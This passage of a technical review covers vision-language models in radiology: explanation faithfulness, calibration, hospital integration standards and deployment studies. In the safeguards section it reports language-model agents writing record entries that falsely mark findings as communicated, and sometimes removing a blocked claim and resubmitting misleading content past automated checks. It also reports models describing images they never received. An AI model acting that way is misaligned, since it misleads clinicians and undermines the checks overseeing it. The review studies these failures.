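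That result is less reassuring for someone using the map to catch errors. Of every 100 chest cases, about 39 had a wrong answer and 10 had a misplaced map. Even if all 10 misplaced maps came with wrong answers, the other 29 wrong answers, or 74% of the errors, had a well-placed map. On the fracture images, at least 11% of cases had a correct answer and a map that missed the fracture. A well-placed map also shows only that the highlighted region matches a radiologist's judgment, not that the region produced the answer.

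In *CheXthought*, Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026) tried to train a model to focus on the areas that radiologists examine. They collected 103,592 spoken interpretations of 50,312 chest radiographs from 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries. The participants explained their reasoning while tracing the relevant areas with a cursor. The team then trained one model on the transcripts and another on the transcripts plus the cursor positions.

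Radiologists rated the second model's written descriptions of location higher than the first's, at 4.33 against 4.00 out of 5 on one dataset and 4.26 against 3.84 on another. But its Grad-CAM maps matched the radiologists' tracings no better. The average correlation fell from 0.083 to −0.004, both effectively zero. A hospital that had only the heatmaps could not tell whether the model had learned to name the right places without relying more on them, or whether Grad-CAM had failed to detect the change.

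### Findings linked to marked regions

XMedGPT avoids some of this uncertainty by letting a radiologist who doubts a sentence in its report look at the image region the sentence came from. In *Multi-Modal Explainable Medical AI Assistant for Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2025) trained the model to draft chest radiograph reports in five steps. It identifies the anatomical structures, marks each one on the image, describes each marked region, analyzes the findings together and writes the report.

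The regions the model marked had an average IoU of 66.6% with the reference regions, but these were anatomical structures, which are easier to locate than disease. On lesions in images from a Chinese hospital, average IoU was 43.1%, about twice an earlier model's 22.1%. The model did much worse on pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung's arteries) in the hospital's images than in internal test data. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of small targets. When asked to mark something that was not in the image, the model detected the problem 83% of the time. The failures matter because a box marking something absent can look as convincing as a correct one.

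Yang and colleagues also measured how well the intermediate steps agreed with the final report and found a rank correlation of 0.479, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. Even perfect agreement would show only that the steps and the report were consistent, since a model could reach a conclusion early and then generate steps to fit it.

### Written reasoning

Gu and colleagues changed the images and answer options in exam questions, and also read the models' reasoning by hand. They found cases where a model answered correctly but justified its answer with image features, even though it had received no image. When a model did have the image but misread it, further reasoning often reinforced the mistake. In some responses, the model went through the image region by region without getting any closer to the answer.

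Gu and colleagues give no rates, so their audit shows that these failures happen but not how often. In at least some of their examples, they asked GPT-5 for its reasons after it had answered. A justification written after the answer is weaker evidence about how a model reasons than one written before it.

Asadi and colleagues found that reading a model's reasoning carefully does not reliably show whether it used the image. Their small text-only model, trained on chest radiograph questions without the radiographs, wrote some explanations that were indistinguishable from the reference explanations. In *CheXthought*, all four models asked to interpret a missing radiograph reported disease every time, including the two trained on radiologists' reasoning.

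Bhowal and Mahanta (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, tested whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer. They gave two open models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, 1,000 radiology questions each, about half of them with closed answers such as yes or no. After a model wrote its reasoning, a second language model changed one clinical detail in it. For example, it might change "there is a mass" to "there is no mass", which implies that the answer should change from yes to no. The researchers then gave the edited reasoning back to the first model and recorded whether its answer changed to match.

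| How the model received the edited text | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| As separate evidence in the prompt | 33.3% | 55.9% |
| As the model's own preceding words | 73.5% | 61.6% |

Rewording the evidence without changing its clinical content altered only 1.7% of LLaVA-Med's answers and 2.8% of MedGemma's, so random instability does not explain these results. When the edited text replaced the model's own words, both models followed it more often than not. This is evidence that written reasoning influences the models' answers. But LLaVA-Med failed to follow the edited text in about a quarter of cases, and MedGemma in more than a third. Edits that swapped left and right had the least effect in both models, which is worrying because confusing the two sides can harm a patient.

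The size of the effect also depends on how the test presents the text. LLaVA-Med adopted 34.3% of edits, but 16.0% when the text was labelled as the model's own earlier finding. The label made no significant difference to MedGemma. The strongest version of the test requires control over the words that precede the answer, so outside researchers can't run it on commercial models that don't allow this.

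Faithful reasoning is not necessarily safe. In this experiment the image never changed, so a model that followed the edited text was relying on its written reasoning over the radiograph. In ordinary use, an early misreading could carry through to the answer in the same way. This may be why asking for reasoning often fails to improve accuracy. When Gu and colleagues asked for it on about 100 questions, every model they tested except o4-mini did worse. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*, also found that general and medical models often did better when they answered directly. They suggest that models perceive subtle signs in medical images poorly, and that long reasoning compounds the initial uncertainty.

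Sharma, Long and colleagues asked three radiologists to rate written reasoning for 300 chest radiographs without knowing who or what had produced it. On a five-point scale, the radiologists who had contributed to *CheXthought* averaged 4.81, GPT-5.2 4.14, MedGemma 1.5 4.13 and Claude Opus 4.5 3.89. The gap was wider for describing where a finding was, with the contributors averaging 4.88 and Claude Opus 4.5 averaging 3.50. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were also worse at this on abnormal radiographs than on normal ones. Although all the reasoning was in a common format, the raters may have recognised the contributors' reasoning because it was transcribed speech. The scores measure whether the reasoning was correct and well supported, but not whether it produced the answer.

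The same team tested how much models rely on the image by blacking out the region that showed the disease. MedGemma 1.5 still reported the hidden finding in 47.4% of cases, while the model trained on transcripts and cursor positions did so in 4%. Training on human reasoning therefore seems to make a model rely more on the image, although a model that reports few findings would also do well on this test.

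### Confidence estimates

A vision-language model's text doesn't come with a probability of being correct, so developers have to estimate it. Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) compared two main approaches in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*. One is to ask the model the same question 20 times and measure how often the answers agree. The other is to ask the model how confident it is.

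All eight open models in the main comparison were overconfident by 19 to 34 percentage points. Qwen3-VL-32B's average confidence was 95%, but only 65% of its answers were correct. Larger models were not consistently better calibrated, and no change to the prompt reliably fixed the problem.

A simple correction works much better. Platt scaling uses cases with known answers to fit a curve that converts raw confidence into a more realistic figure. Researchers often measure the result as expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

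ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. For medium-sized models that output their own confidence estimates, the correction reduced this error from 0.243 to 0.038 on closed questions and from 0.419 to 0.042 on open ones.

A well-calibrated model can still be as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. If a model is right 65% of the time and reports 65% confidence in every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but a radiologist can't tell which answers to check. The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.551 on closed questions when the researchers estimated confidence from repeated answers. Platt scaling left this unchanged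 because it doesn't alter the order of the confidence scores. Adding a measure of whether the answer depended on the image raised AUC by an average of 5.3 percentage points across the eight models.

XMedGPT's reliability index checks each sentence of a report by questioning the model repeatedly. If a draft mentions a small effusion on the left, the software asks the model separately whether there is an effusion, where it is and how large it is. It then labels the sentence high, medium or low reliability according to how consistently the answers support it. In 200 chest radiograph cases, AUC rose from 0.676 with one question per sentence to 0.764 with five. Even with five questions, if one wrong and one correct sentence were compared, the wrong one would rank higher nearly a quarter of the time. The index can also rate a wrong sentence as reliable if the model misreads the image the same way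 each time.

Harrison.Rad 1.5 bases its estimate on internal signals, such as how widely the model spreads its attention over the input. Mall and colleagues describe the resulting labels as a relative guide and have not yet calibrated them. In their published examples, the corrected score was about 0.80 for a lung mass, 0.80 to 0.82 for an ankle fracture and 0.76 for an X-ray of a hand from the 1890s. Scores this close together would do little to help a radiologist decide what to check.

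They also gave the model an artificial chest radiograph containing an apple. It identified the apple as a breast implant and remained highly confident when challenged. Its confidence can therefore be just as steady when it is wrong, although in the lung mass example they had treated steady confidence under questioning as a sign that the model's certainty was genuine. Mall and colleagues say that the company's system tries to reject unfamiliar images before the model reads them, which is probably a better defence than the score.

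Doctors' expressions of confidence are imperfect too. In *CheXthought*, only 54.3% of interpretations were confident and agreed with the original report, or hedged and disagreed with it. That report was one radiologist's opinion, so some of the mismatches may have been errors in the report. The team also trained its model to predict how often radiologists would disagree about an image, and the predictions closely matched the observed rates. Clinicians may find it easier to act on a warning that colleagues would probably disagree than on a score based on the model's internal signals.

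### Do explanations help clinicians?

The clearest test of whether explanations are useful is to give clinicians the same kind of AI advice with and without them. In the medical experiment of *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest radiographs. Their balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 79.1% with unexplained AI and 83.8% with explainable AI, a difference of 4.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3).

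Both groups detected 90.4% of the disease. If 90.4% is the sensitivity, specificity must have risen from about 68% to 77%, so the explanations helped radiologists dismiss false alarms but not find more lesions. The task was a single yes-or-no decision, which is much simpler than checking a full report.

Other experiments, described earlier, suggest that the benefit depends on the kind of explanation. Heatmaps made radiologists in Milan less likely to follow wrong advice, while better-written reasons made readers in Seoul more likely to accept wrong advice. This may be because a radiologist can immediately compare a highlighted area with the image, while well-written prose may sound convincing even when it is false. The tasks and models differed too much to confirm this.

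*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* compared three types of explanation for software that judges how far a cancer has spread. Radiologists who could check individual lesions noticed local errors but could not assess how the software had reached the overall stage. They most trusted an explanation that followed clinical reasoning, though it took more mental effort. A more abstract display often undermined their trust. These findings come from interviews, so they describe the radiologists' experience better than their accuracy.

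Many studies measure clinicians' trust instead of testing whether explanations are true and useful. This can be misleading, because more trust is harmful when the advice is wrong. In *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, a systematic review, four of seven imaging studies found that explanations were associated with greater trust. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports better accuracy, but clinicians rated their trust lower when the system showed how each feature had contributed (4.62, against 4.95 for a standard clinical score). Some of that lower trust may have been healthy caution.

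XMedGPT's developers had senior doctors compare reports by junior doctors who had used XMedGPT with reports by junior doctors who had used another AI model. Because the models themselves differed, this comparison can't show how much of any benefit came from the marked regions and reliability labels and how much came from better drafts.

### Should explanation be a requirement?

Mall and colleagues argue that explanations let a reader trace why a model gave an answer, judge how reliable it is and learn where the model is weak. The case for explanations is stronger when the clinician is responsible for the result, since it seems unfair to blame someone for advice they could not check. Clinicians also can't tell from a model's average accuracy whether its answer for a particular patient is right.

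The best-known statement of the opposing view is *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam. Its supporters would rather rely on thorough testing of a model's performance than on explanations. Doctors have long prescribed drugs without fully understanding how they work, because trials showed that the drugs were effective. An explanation that looks right but doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer can do harm by making a wrong answer seem more credible.

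The evidence supports doubts about whether explanations reflect how models reach their answers. Heatmaps often miss the evidence a model used, and written reasoning can describe images the model was never given. It would therefore be unwise to accept a poorly tested model because its explanations seem good. But performance testing also has gaps, since a model's accuracy can fall at a new hospital and the drop may go unnoticed for some time. Clinicians who can check individual answers may catch some of those errors.

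Much of the disagreement eases if models are required to give evidence a clinician can verify, rather than an account of their inner workings. If a model draws a box marked "fracture" on an image, a radiologist can check whether the box contains a fracture without knowing why the model drew it. An experiment can test whether such boxes reduce errors in practice by showing clinicians the same right and wrong outputs with and without the boxes.

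Missed findings are harder to deal with, because the model gives no box, reasoning or confidence score for a lesion it did not detect. XMedGPT's region-by-region descriptions do record when the model labelled an area normal, but the radiologist still has to examine that area to find a missed lesion.

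## Connecting a model to hospital systems

In the tests described so far, researchers gave the model its images and text. In a hospital, several programs, usually from different companies, must send the model the right image with the right patient's details, then show its text to the radiologist in time to be useful. Even an accurate model can produce a wrong draft if it receives the wrong image or details.

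### One radiograph from order to signed report

DICOM is the standard format for medical images. Each file holds the image and a header that gives the patient's name and ID, the type of examination and the scanner settings. FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), from the standards body HL7, is a format for health record data, with separate units for a patient, an order or a report. Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise (IHE), an initiative of healthcare professionals and companies, writes profiles that specify how different products should use these standards together for a particular job.

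A chest radiograph passes through six steps:

1. A doctor orders the examination in the electronic health record. The order travels to the X-ray machine's worklist, where the radiographer picks the patient from a list instead of typing the details.
2. The machine writes the image as a DICOM file, copies the patient's details into the header and sends the file to the image archive.
3. The archive sends the image to the model server. The health record supplies the reason for the examination and any earlier reports, through FHIR or older HL7 messages.
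4. The model server returns a coded finding, an alert or a draft report.
5. The radiologist opens the examination in an image viewer and a reporting program, which must both show the same patient, and edits the draft.
6. The radiologist signs the report, and the reporting program sends it to the health record.

IHE has a profile for nearly every step, but most are still in trial implementation. At that stage, companies can build a profile into their products and test those products together at events called Connectathons, and IHE may still change the text. The table follows IHE's official list, *Radiology (RAD) Domain*, as of August 2026.

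| Job | IHE profile | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering and taking the image | Scheduled Workflow.b | Final text since 2020 |
| Correcting a patient's identity | Patient Information Reconciliation | Final text |
| Fetching earlier images from elsewhere | Import and Display of External Priors | Trial since 2019 |
| Running the model | AI Workflow for Imaging | Trial since 2020 |
| Storing and showing its findings | AI Results (AIR) | Trial, revised August 2025 |
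| Reordering the reading list | Prioritization of Worklists for Reporting | Trial since 2023 |
| Linking viewer, AI tools and reporting program | Integrated Reporting Applications | Trial since 2023 |
| Recording whether a reader accepted a finding | AI Result Assessment for Imaging (AIRA) | Trial since June 2025 |
| Encoding the finished report | Imaging Diagnostic Report | Draft, public comment in spring 2026 |
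| Logging events | Standardized Operational Log of Events | Trial, revised 2023 |

IHE normally expects trial profiles to be stable enough for everyday use, but a July working version of its *Imaging Diagnostic Report* (2026) does not yet recommend using the report format in production. *IHE AI Profiles for Radiology and Integration into Radiology Reports* (Kämmerer, 2026) lists seven profiles that together support reporting with AI, and only Scheduled Workflow.b has reached final text. A hospital therefore has to ask each supplier which profiles and versions its product supports.

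FHIR is also changing. The current version is Release 5, on which IHE built Integrated Reporting Applications. HL7 is voting on Release 6, which may break compatibility with Release 5, and expects at least one more round of voting after the *R6 Ballot (2nd Full Ballot)*. Once HL7 approves Release 6, it will allow no further breaking changes to the approved content.

### What the standards leave open for draft reports

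IHE's *AI Results (AIR)* profile (2022) suits software that detects findings better than software that writes text. Under the profile, the model's output goes into the image archive as coded DICOM objects, such as a measurement, an outlined region or an entry recording that pneumothorax is absent. One viewer can then display results from many companies, and other software can act on them. In that version, IHE left out text for insertion into reports and had not settled how to encode confidence. A developer could extract coded findings from a model's draft report, but extraction could introduce errors and might lose the doubt in a phrase such as "possible small effusion".

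The profiles for later steps don't fill this gap. IHE's *AI Result Assessment for Imaging (AIRA)* (2025) lets a hospital record which AI results its readers rejected and track the number over time. But it covers individual items, such as a nodule or its diameter, and IHE excluded the reporting program from it, so it has no obvious place to record a reworded sentence. IHE's *Imaging Diagnostic Report (IDR)* (2026) covers the format of the finished report but not the process of writing it.

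IHE's *Integrated Reporting Applications* (2023) uses the FHIRcast standard to keep the viewer, AI tools and reporting program on the same patient and to share new data, such as measurements, between them. Getting a draft into a radiologist's usual template may still require work specific to the reporting program.

Text that a model and a radiologist wrote together is also hard to label. HL7's guide *AI Transparency on FHIR* proposes a tag for data that AI has influenced, with further details about the software and its role. A tag on a whole report would not show which sentences the model wrote. Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026) describes how one team solves a similar problem with dictation. The team saves the speech-recognition text as a separate item, with its own history, before another AI tool processes it. A hospital could likewise keep the model's draft alongside the signed report.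 In August 2026 the HL7 group was still working towards the first trial-use publication of its guide, which it planned to test in September.

### Two ways to deliver a draft

Northwestern Medicine, a system of 12 hospitals, built its own model into its existing software. In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025) describe a server that receives images and clinical data as soon as the X-ray machine finishes. The model receives the current radiograph and one earlier study. Its prompt includes the reason for the examination, the time since the earlier study and the radiologist's name, which probably helps it match their style. The model writes a draft in a median of 3 seconds. The draft appears as fields in a template that the radiologist can select in PowerScribe, the hospital's reporting program.

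The server logs every draft, whether the radiologist used it, the final report and the time taken, so Huang and colleagues could measure how much radiologists changed the drafts. The median number of word changes was 31% of the draft's length for chest radiographs and 63% for other radiographs. A hospital could use such a log to detect when drafts start to need more editing. A fall in editing would be harder to interpret, because it could mean better drafts or less careful checking.

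Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a simpler arrangement in a trial at three Chinese hospitals, described in *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*. They ran their model, Janus-Pro-CXR, on a separate computer that received the radiograph and a basic history over the local network and returned the report text to the radiologist's workstation. The radiologist copied the text into the reporting system and edited it, and a senior radiologist reviewed and signed the result.

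Bai and colleagues estimate that the whole process, including copying and pasting, takes about three seconds. This is probably a best case, because the model alone needs one or two seconds on a laptop with a consumer graphics card, which leaves only a second or two for a person to switch windows and paste.

A hospital can install a separate computer without changing the reporting system, reporting can continue if that computer crashes, and the images can stay on the hospital's own network. The main weakness is manual copying, because the pasted text carries no patient number or model version. A distracted radiologist could paste one patient's report into another's record without any warning. In both studies radiologists finished reports faster with drafts, but neither study compared the two methods of delivery.

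### Late, missing and changed inputs

Northwestern also tested an alert system in shadow deployment, which showed how late data can cause an unwanted alert. The software looked for drafts that described a collapsed lung needing urgent attention. It was meant to exclude patients whose doctors would already expect one, such as after chest surgery. It raised 78 alerts in 80 days. Radiologists, who could not see the alerts, called the patient's clinical team in 30 of those cases.

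Six of the 30 cases should not have met the criteria, but the patients' locations and earlier imaging reports reached the health record too late for the software to exclude them. A radiologist had called about each of the six, so the findings were probably real, and the harm from showing these alerts would have been unnecessary interruptions. Huang and colleagues do not say how many of the other 48 alerts involved late data, so six may be an undercount.

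The software's alerts were ready a median of 24 seconds after the examination, while radiologists called after a median of 24.5 minutes. The software could have waited five minutes for missing data and still typically been much faster than the radiologists, although some reports might take longer to arrive. It could also recheck an alert whenever new data came in.

Earlier images may be missing, often because another hospital took them. Without them, the model cannot determine whether a shadow is new, but it may still describe the shadow as unchanged. The main Janus-Pro-CXR trial avoided this problem by enrolling only patients who had no earlier chest radiographs for comparison. Bai and colleagues also tried the model on 50 stored cases with earlier radiographs, but they acknowledge that it still needs full prospective testing on changes over time.

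Mixing up patients is more dangerous because the draft can look complete. The viewer and the reporting program may show different patients, or staff may register an unconscious patient under a temporary name and correct it later. Restrepo and colleagues found that a model may follow the wrong patient's text even when the radiograph contradicts it. IHE's Patient Information Reconciliation profile covers corrections to a patient's identity, but each correction also has to reach the model server, or the draft may keep the old details.

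Changes to the X-ray machine can be hard to notice. New processing software might sharpen or brighten every radiograph, so that they no longer resemble the model's training images. Technologists in the Janus-Pro-CXR trial checked every image for blur, position and exposure, and the researchers excluded any that were poor, so the results don't show how the model would handle such images. Huang and colleagues at Northwestern say longer study is needed to find out whether performance drifts.

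The model can also change without notice. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in October 2026. OpenAI offered no dated version of one of them, GPT-6.1-Sol, so it could update the model without changing the name. For the models on their own server, the researchers recorded a digital fingerprint of each file, which would reveal any change. A hospital that relies on an outside service can't do this and would need a contract that guarantees a fixed version or advance notice of changes.

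### Automatic checks on what enters the record

That study, at the Charité hospital in Berlin, mainly tested how well automatic checks stop errors before they enter a patient's record. The six language models acted as agents, searching simulated records and writing entries by calling software functions. They prepared notes for cancer meetings, updated follow-up recommendations and recorded whether anyone had communicated an urgent finding. The researchers invented 48 cases and made a second version of 43 of them, in which one document contained a plausible false statement. For example, an outside letter named the wrong side for a collapsed lung.

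Each agent worked through every version under three levels of protection. The first had only basic checks, including one for entries that mixed up patients. The second added 11 fixed rules, for example that a cited report must exist, be current and belong to the same examination. The third also used a language model, Gemma 4 31B, to compare each proposed entry with the source documents. If an entry was blocked, the agent received the reason and could revise the entry up to twice.

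| Protection | Attempts with a high-severity error | Blocks | Share of blocks that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic checks | 19.4% | 0 | Not applicable |
| Basic checks and rules | 16.7% | 196 | 36% |
| Basic checks, rules and language model | 13.2% | 595 | 32% |

The full set of checks prevented about a third of high-severity errors, which were those that could have had immediate consequences for a patient. The 2.8-point fall with the rules alone could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 6.1 points to a rise of 0.5.

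In one case, a rule successfully blocked an agent's entry in the summary of a CT scan that showed a blood clot in the lung. The agent had added a finding from the previous day's radiograph and marked it as already communicated, so a reader could have concluded that someone had told the patient's doctors about the CT result. The rule blocked the entry because the cited report belonged to a different examination.

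Such rules check where a statement came from, but not whether it is true. The agents opened the misleading document in 83% of attempts, whether or not a serious error followed, and 58% of the serious errors they wrote in those cases cited it. They had usually read the false information and treated it as true. Using a more powerful checker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, with two of the agents did not reduce errors further.

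About two in three blocks were unnecessary. This did no detectable harm in the simulation because the agent could try again, but in a hospital a person might have to review each one. Better rules could reduce this burden, since with rules alone, half of the unnecessary blocks came from a single rule that rejected any status claim for which the team had not written a check. A serious error remained in 24% of attempts with at least one justified block, sometimes because the agent removed the blocked claim and resubmitted the misleading content.

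The choice of agent mattered more than the checks. With only basic checks, the rate of serious errors ranged from 7.3% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 27.1% for GLM-5.3. Another Claude model had helped draft the cases, which may have given Sonnet an advantage. All the material was German text without images, so the results apply to draft radiograph reports only by analogy. Similar rules could catch a draft that cites an earlier scan that doesn't exist, or describes the left knee when the order was for the right. A text-only checker would miss an invented nodule if no document contradicted it.

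### Tests before go-live

A hospital can find many of these faults by running the complete system on test patients. To check that messages conform to the standard, it can borrow a method from IHE. IHE Europe's *AIR_Test_Data* provides sample AI results, and a monitor at the Connectathon watches how each product displays them. The hospital's own samples should include a normal result, an abnormal one, a failed run and a long draft with symbols and line breaks. Staff should then compare the report in the health record with the one the radiologist signed, because a message that follows the standard can still lose a line of text.

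Tests of patient matching should include cases that could cause mix-ups. Staff can create test records for two patients with the same name, give one patient two examinations on the same day, correct a patient's identity after the scan, and switch patients while a draft is loading. In each case, the draft should appear only with the examination it describes. If radiologists have to copy and paste drafts, the test should be run under ordinary working conditions, with interruptions.

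Delay tests should measure the whole route from X-ray machine to reporting program at the busiest time of day. The model's speed may matter little. Northwestern's alert system screened 97,651 radiographs in 80 days, or about 1,220 a day. The model would need only about an hour to draft a day's reports if it processed them one at a time at 3 seconds each. Bursts of work, slow networks and late data are more likely to cause delays. Extra AI steps can make processing time matter more. The agents in Berlin averaged between 25 and 481 seconds per task, excluding the checker's time. Staff should look at the slowest cases as well as the median, and record how often the model started before all its inputs had arrived.

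Staff can test the fallback by switching off the model server during a practice session and checking whether radiologists can still report as usual. A missing draft must not look like a normal result. Software can distinguish "pneumothorax absent" from a failure to run if findings are coded, but not if it only has an empty text field. The hospital also has to decide what happens if a checker fails. In the Berlin study, a failure blocked the entry, which is cautious for a draft but could be dangerous for an urgent alert. When the server restarts, old drafts must not overwrite reports that radiologists have signed in the meantime.

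An audit log is useful only if someone can reconstruct a case from it. To check this, staff can choose several signed test reports and try to recover the images and text the model received, the arrival time of each item, the model version, the draft, the edits and the name of the person who signed. After go-live, they can run the same stored cases every week and after each software update to detect unannounced changes to the model. Some models word the same answer differently each time, so staff should compare the findings, not the wording. Stored images can't reveal a change in the X-ray machine, so the hospital also has to compare new images with older ones, for example by tracking their average brightness.

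## Studies on live patients

Few researchers have tested a multimodal model on patients during their care. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid review*, searched the literature on multimodal language models in healthcare in August 2024 and analysed 39 studies. Only one (3%) demonstrated clinical deployment. About two-thirds reported the model's accuracy, but only 18% sorted its failures by type.

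Most of the live studies described below appeared after that search, so the 3% figure is out of date. Such evidence is still rare, however, as the more recent review by Huang, Zhu and Ni confirmed for AI-written reports. The live studies also differ in how well they separate the effect of the AI from other factors that affect a radiologist's speed and accuracy.

### Running the model unseen

In a shadow deployment, a model runs on patients in their natural mix, with the usual gaps in their records, but the clinicians treating them don't see its output. The output therefore can't harm or help the patients, and the hospital doesn't learn how clinicians would respond to it.

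Northwestern Medicine ran its alerts for urgent collapsed lungs this way from 5 February to 24 April 2024, on 97,651 radiographs from 73,881 patients. Huang and colleagues at Northwestern then reviewed the radiologists' final reports. In 33 cases, the radiograph showed a collapsed lung, the case met the system's criteria, and the radiologist had called the clinical team. The software flagged 24 of the 33, a sensitivity of 73%. In eight of the nine cases it missed, the radiologist had described the collapse as small, suspected or uncertain.

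The radiologists' reports confirmed a collapsed lung in 56 of the software's 78 alerts (72%), but only 24 (31%) were the unexpected, urgent cases that the system was meant to find.

Its specificity was 99.9%, but that figure means little by itself because only about one radiograph in 3,000 was a target case. At this volume, small differences in specificity greatly change the number of false alerts. Huang and colleagues cite specificities of 98% to 100% for commercial software that detects collapsed lungs. At 98%, the hospital would have had about 1,950 false alerts in the 80 days, or 24 a day, instead of 54 in total.

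In these figures, the radiologist's report counts as correct, so an alert for a collapsed lung that the radiologist overlooked would count as false. The alerts might also have helped some patients whose clinicians were late to notice a collapsed lung. The emergency department sent one patient home after a preliminary reading missed a large collapse, and called the patient back six hours later. The team treating another patient for suspected pneumonia learned of the collapse only when the patient's oxygen level fell, 11 hours after the radiograph.

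### How many cases a hospital needs

A sensitivity based on 33 cases is imprecise. With so few cases, Wilson's formula gives a more reliable 95% interval than the simplest method. Here p is the observed sensitivity (24/33, or 0.727), n is the number of true cases (33), and z is 1.96, the value for 95% confidence:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The interval runs from 56% to 85%. The commercial systems that Huang and colleagues cite had sensitivities of 63% to 90%, so the study can't show whether Northwestern's software was better or worse than those.

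A hospital can estimate beforehand how many cases it needs. Suppose it expects a sensitivity of about 90% and wants to know the true figure to within five percentage points. A simpler formula is good enough for planning, with d as the margin of error:

n = z² × p(1 − p) ÷ d² = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 139

The hospital needs 139 patients with the condition. At Northwestern's rate of 33 cases in 97,651 radiographs, it would have to screen about 411,000 radiographs to find them. That would take Northwestern's 12 hospitals about 11 months, and it would take a hospital with a tenth of their combined volume more than nine years.

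For a finding present in 5% of radiographs, 2,780 radiographs would be enough. Shadow deployment can therefore measure performance on common findings quickly, but for rare emergencies a hospital has to pool its results with those of other hospitals or add stored cases. Stored cases provide enough examples but don't test whether the system works when data are late or missing.

### Draft reports before and after

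Northwestern also let some radiologists use the model's draft reports in their daily work. Huang and colleagues compared 11,980 radiographs that these radiologists reported using drafts with 11,980 that they had reported just before they first used one. About four-fifths were chest radiographs. Average documentation time fell by 29.4 seconds (15.5%), from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds. The margin of error was 21.5 seconds, so the true saving could plausibly be as little as 8 seconds or as much as 51.

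In a before-and-after comparison, faster reporting might be due to something other than the AI, such as a software update or a quieter season. To check for this, Huang and colleagues matched each user with a radiologist in the same section who did not use the drafts. This control group reported 10,897 radiographs in each period, and its speed did not detectably change, so a cause that affected the whole department is unlikely.

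The control group does not eliminate self-selection. Northwestern introduced the drafts by location and section, but radiologists with access could choose whether to use them. The analysis included only those who had used a draft at least 10 times, so it left out anyone who tried a few and gave up.

*Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* (Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues, 2026) compared how quickly three radiologists in Munich reported 50 archived radiographs with and without a vision-language model that suggested text as they typed. With the suggestions, one radiologist wrote 27% faster, another 11% faster and the third 9% slower, although only the 27% difference was clearly larger than chance would explain. The radiologist who slowed down accepted 41% of the suggestions, while the other two accepted more than 65%. In a hospital where use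 was voluntary, that radiologist might have stopped using the tool and dropped out of the results.

Northwestern's radiologists could also choose whether to use a draft for each radiograph. The "after" group contains only radiographs for which they used one, whereas the "before" group contains consecutive radiographs. If they ignored the draft on difficult radiographs, the average time would be lower in the "after" group even if the drafts saved no time. The two groups had a similar mix of body parts, but the chest radiographs in one could still be harder than those in the other. Comparing all the radiographs each radiologist read before and after gaining access to drafts, whether or not they used one, would avoid this problem.

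The total time saved is also uncertain. Huang and colleagues put it at just over 63 hours, but 29.4 seconds on each of 11,980 reports comes to about 98 hours. They also estimate that the drafts cut the staffing needed from 79 shifts to 67, which is consistent with the larger figure if a shift lasts eight hours. The smaller figure could be right if the heaviest users, who contributed most of the reports, saved less time per report than the others.

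Radiologists rated 800 of the reports without knowing who had written them or whether the writer had used a draft. They found no significant difference in clinical accuracy or text quality between reports written with and without drafts. This offers some reassurance about common errors, but the study was too small to rule out an increase in rare ones. If drafts doubled the share of reports with a dangerous error from 1% to 2%, a study would need about 2,300 reports in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, and this one had 400.

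Huang and colleagues also counted addenda, the corrections that radiologists add after signing a report. They found 16 among the reports written before the drafts were introduced and 17 among those written with them. With numbers this small, the true rate of addenda could have halved or doubled. The count would also miss any error that a draft introduced and nobody noticed.

### Sessions in a fixed order

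A study in Singapore found a much larger time saving but had a weaker design. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026) had eight radiologists report 1,054 chest radiographs in order of arrival, as was routine. After a four-week break, the same radiologists reported the same radiographs from a list that AI had sorted by urgency. The software, which was not a vision-language model, also looked for ten kinds of finding and offered them as items for a report template that the radiologists had to use.

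The median time to write a report fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds, and to 12 seconds for normal radiographs. The average time from the start of a session to a finished report fell from 876 minutes to 82.

Every radiologist worked without AI first and with AI second, so the design can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of session order. The four weeks between sessions may be long enough to forget most routine radiographs, but the radiologists also had a month to practise with the new system. Only the first session was part of live care, because the patients already had their reports by the second. The hospital's image archive recorded the times in the first session, and the AI platform recorded them in the second.

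Randomising the order of the sessions would have helped the Singapore study separate the effect of AI from the effect of going second. If AI saves time a and going second saves time s, radiologists who use AI second appear to save a + s, and those who use it first appear to save a − s. The average of the two is a, but the Singapore study measured only a + s. The PulmoFoundation trial in pathology randomised the order.

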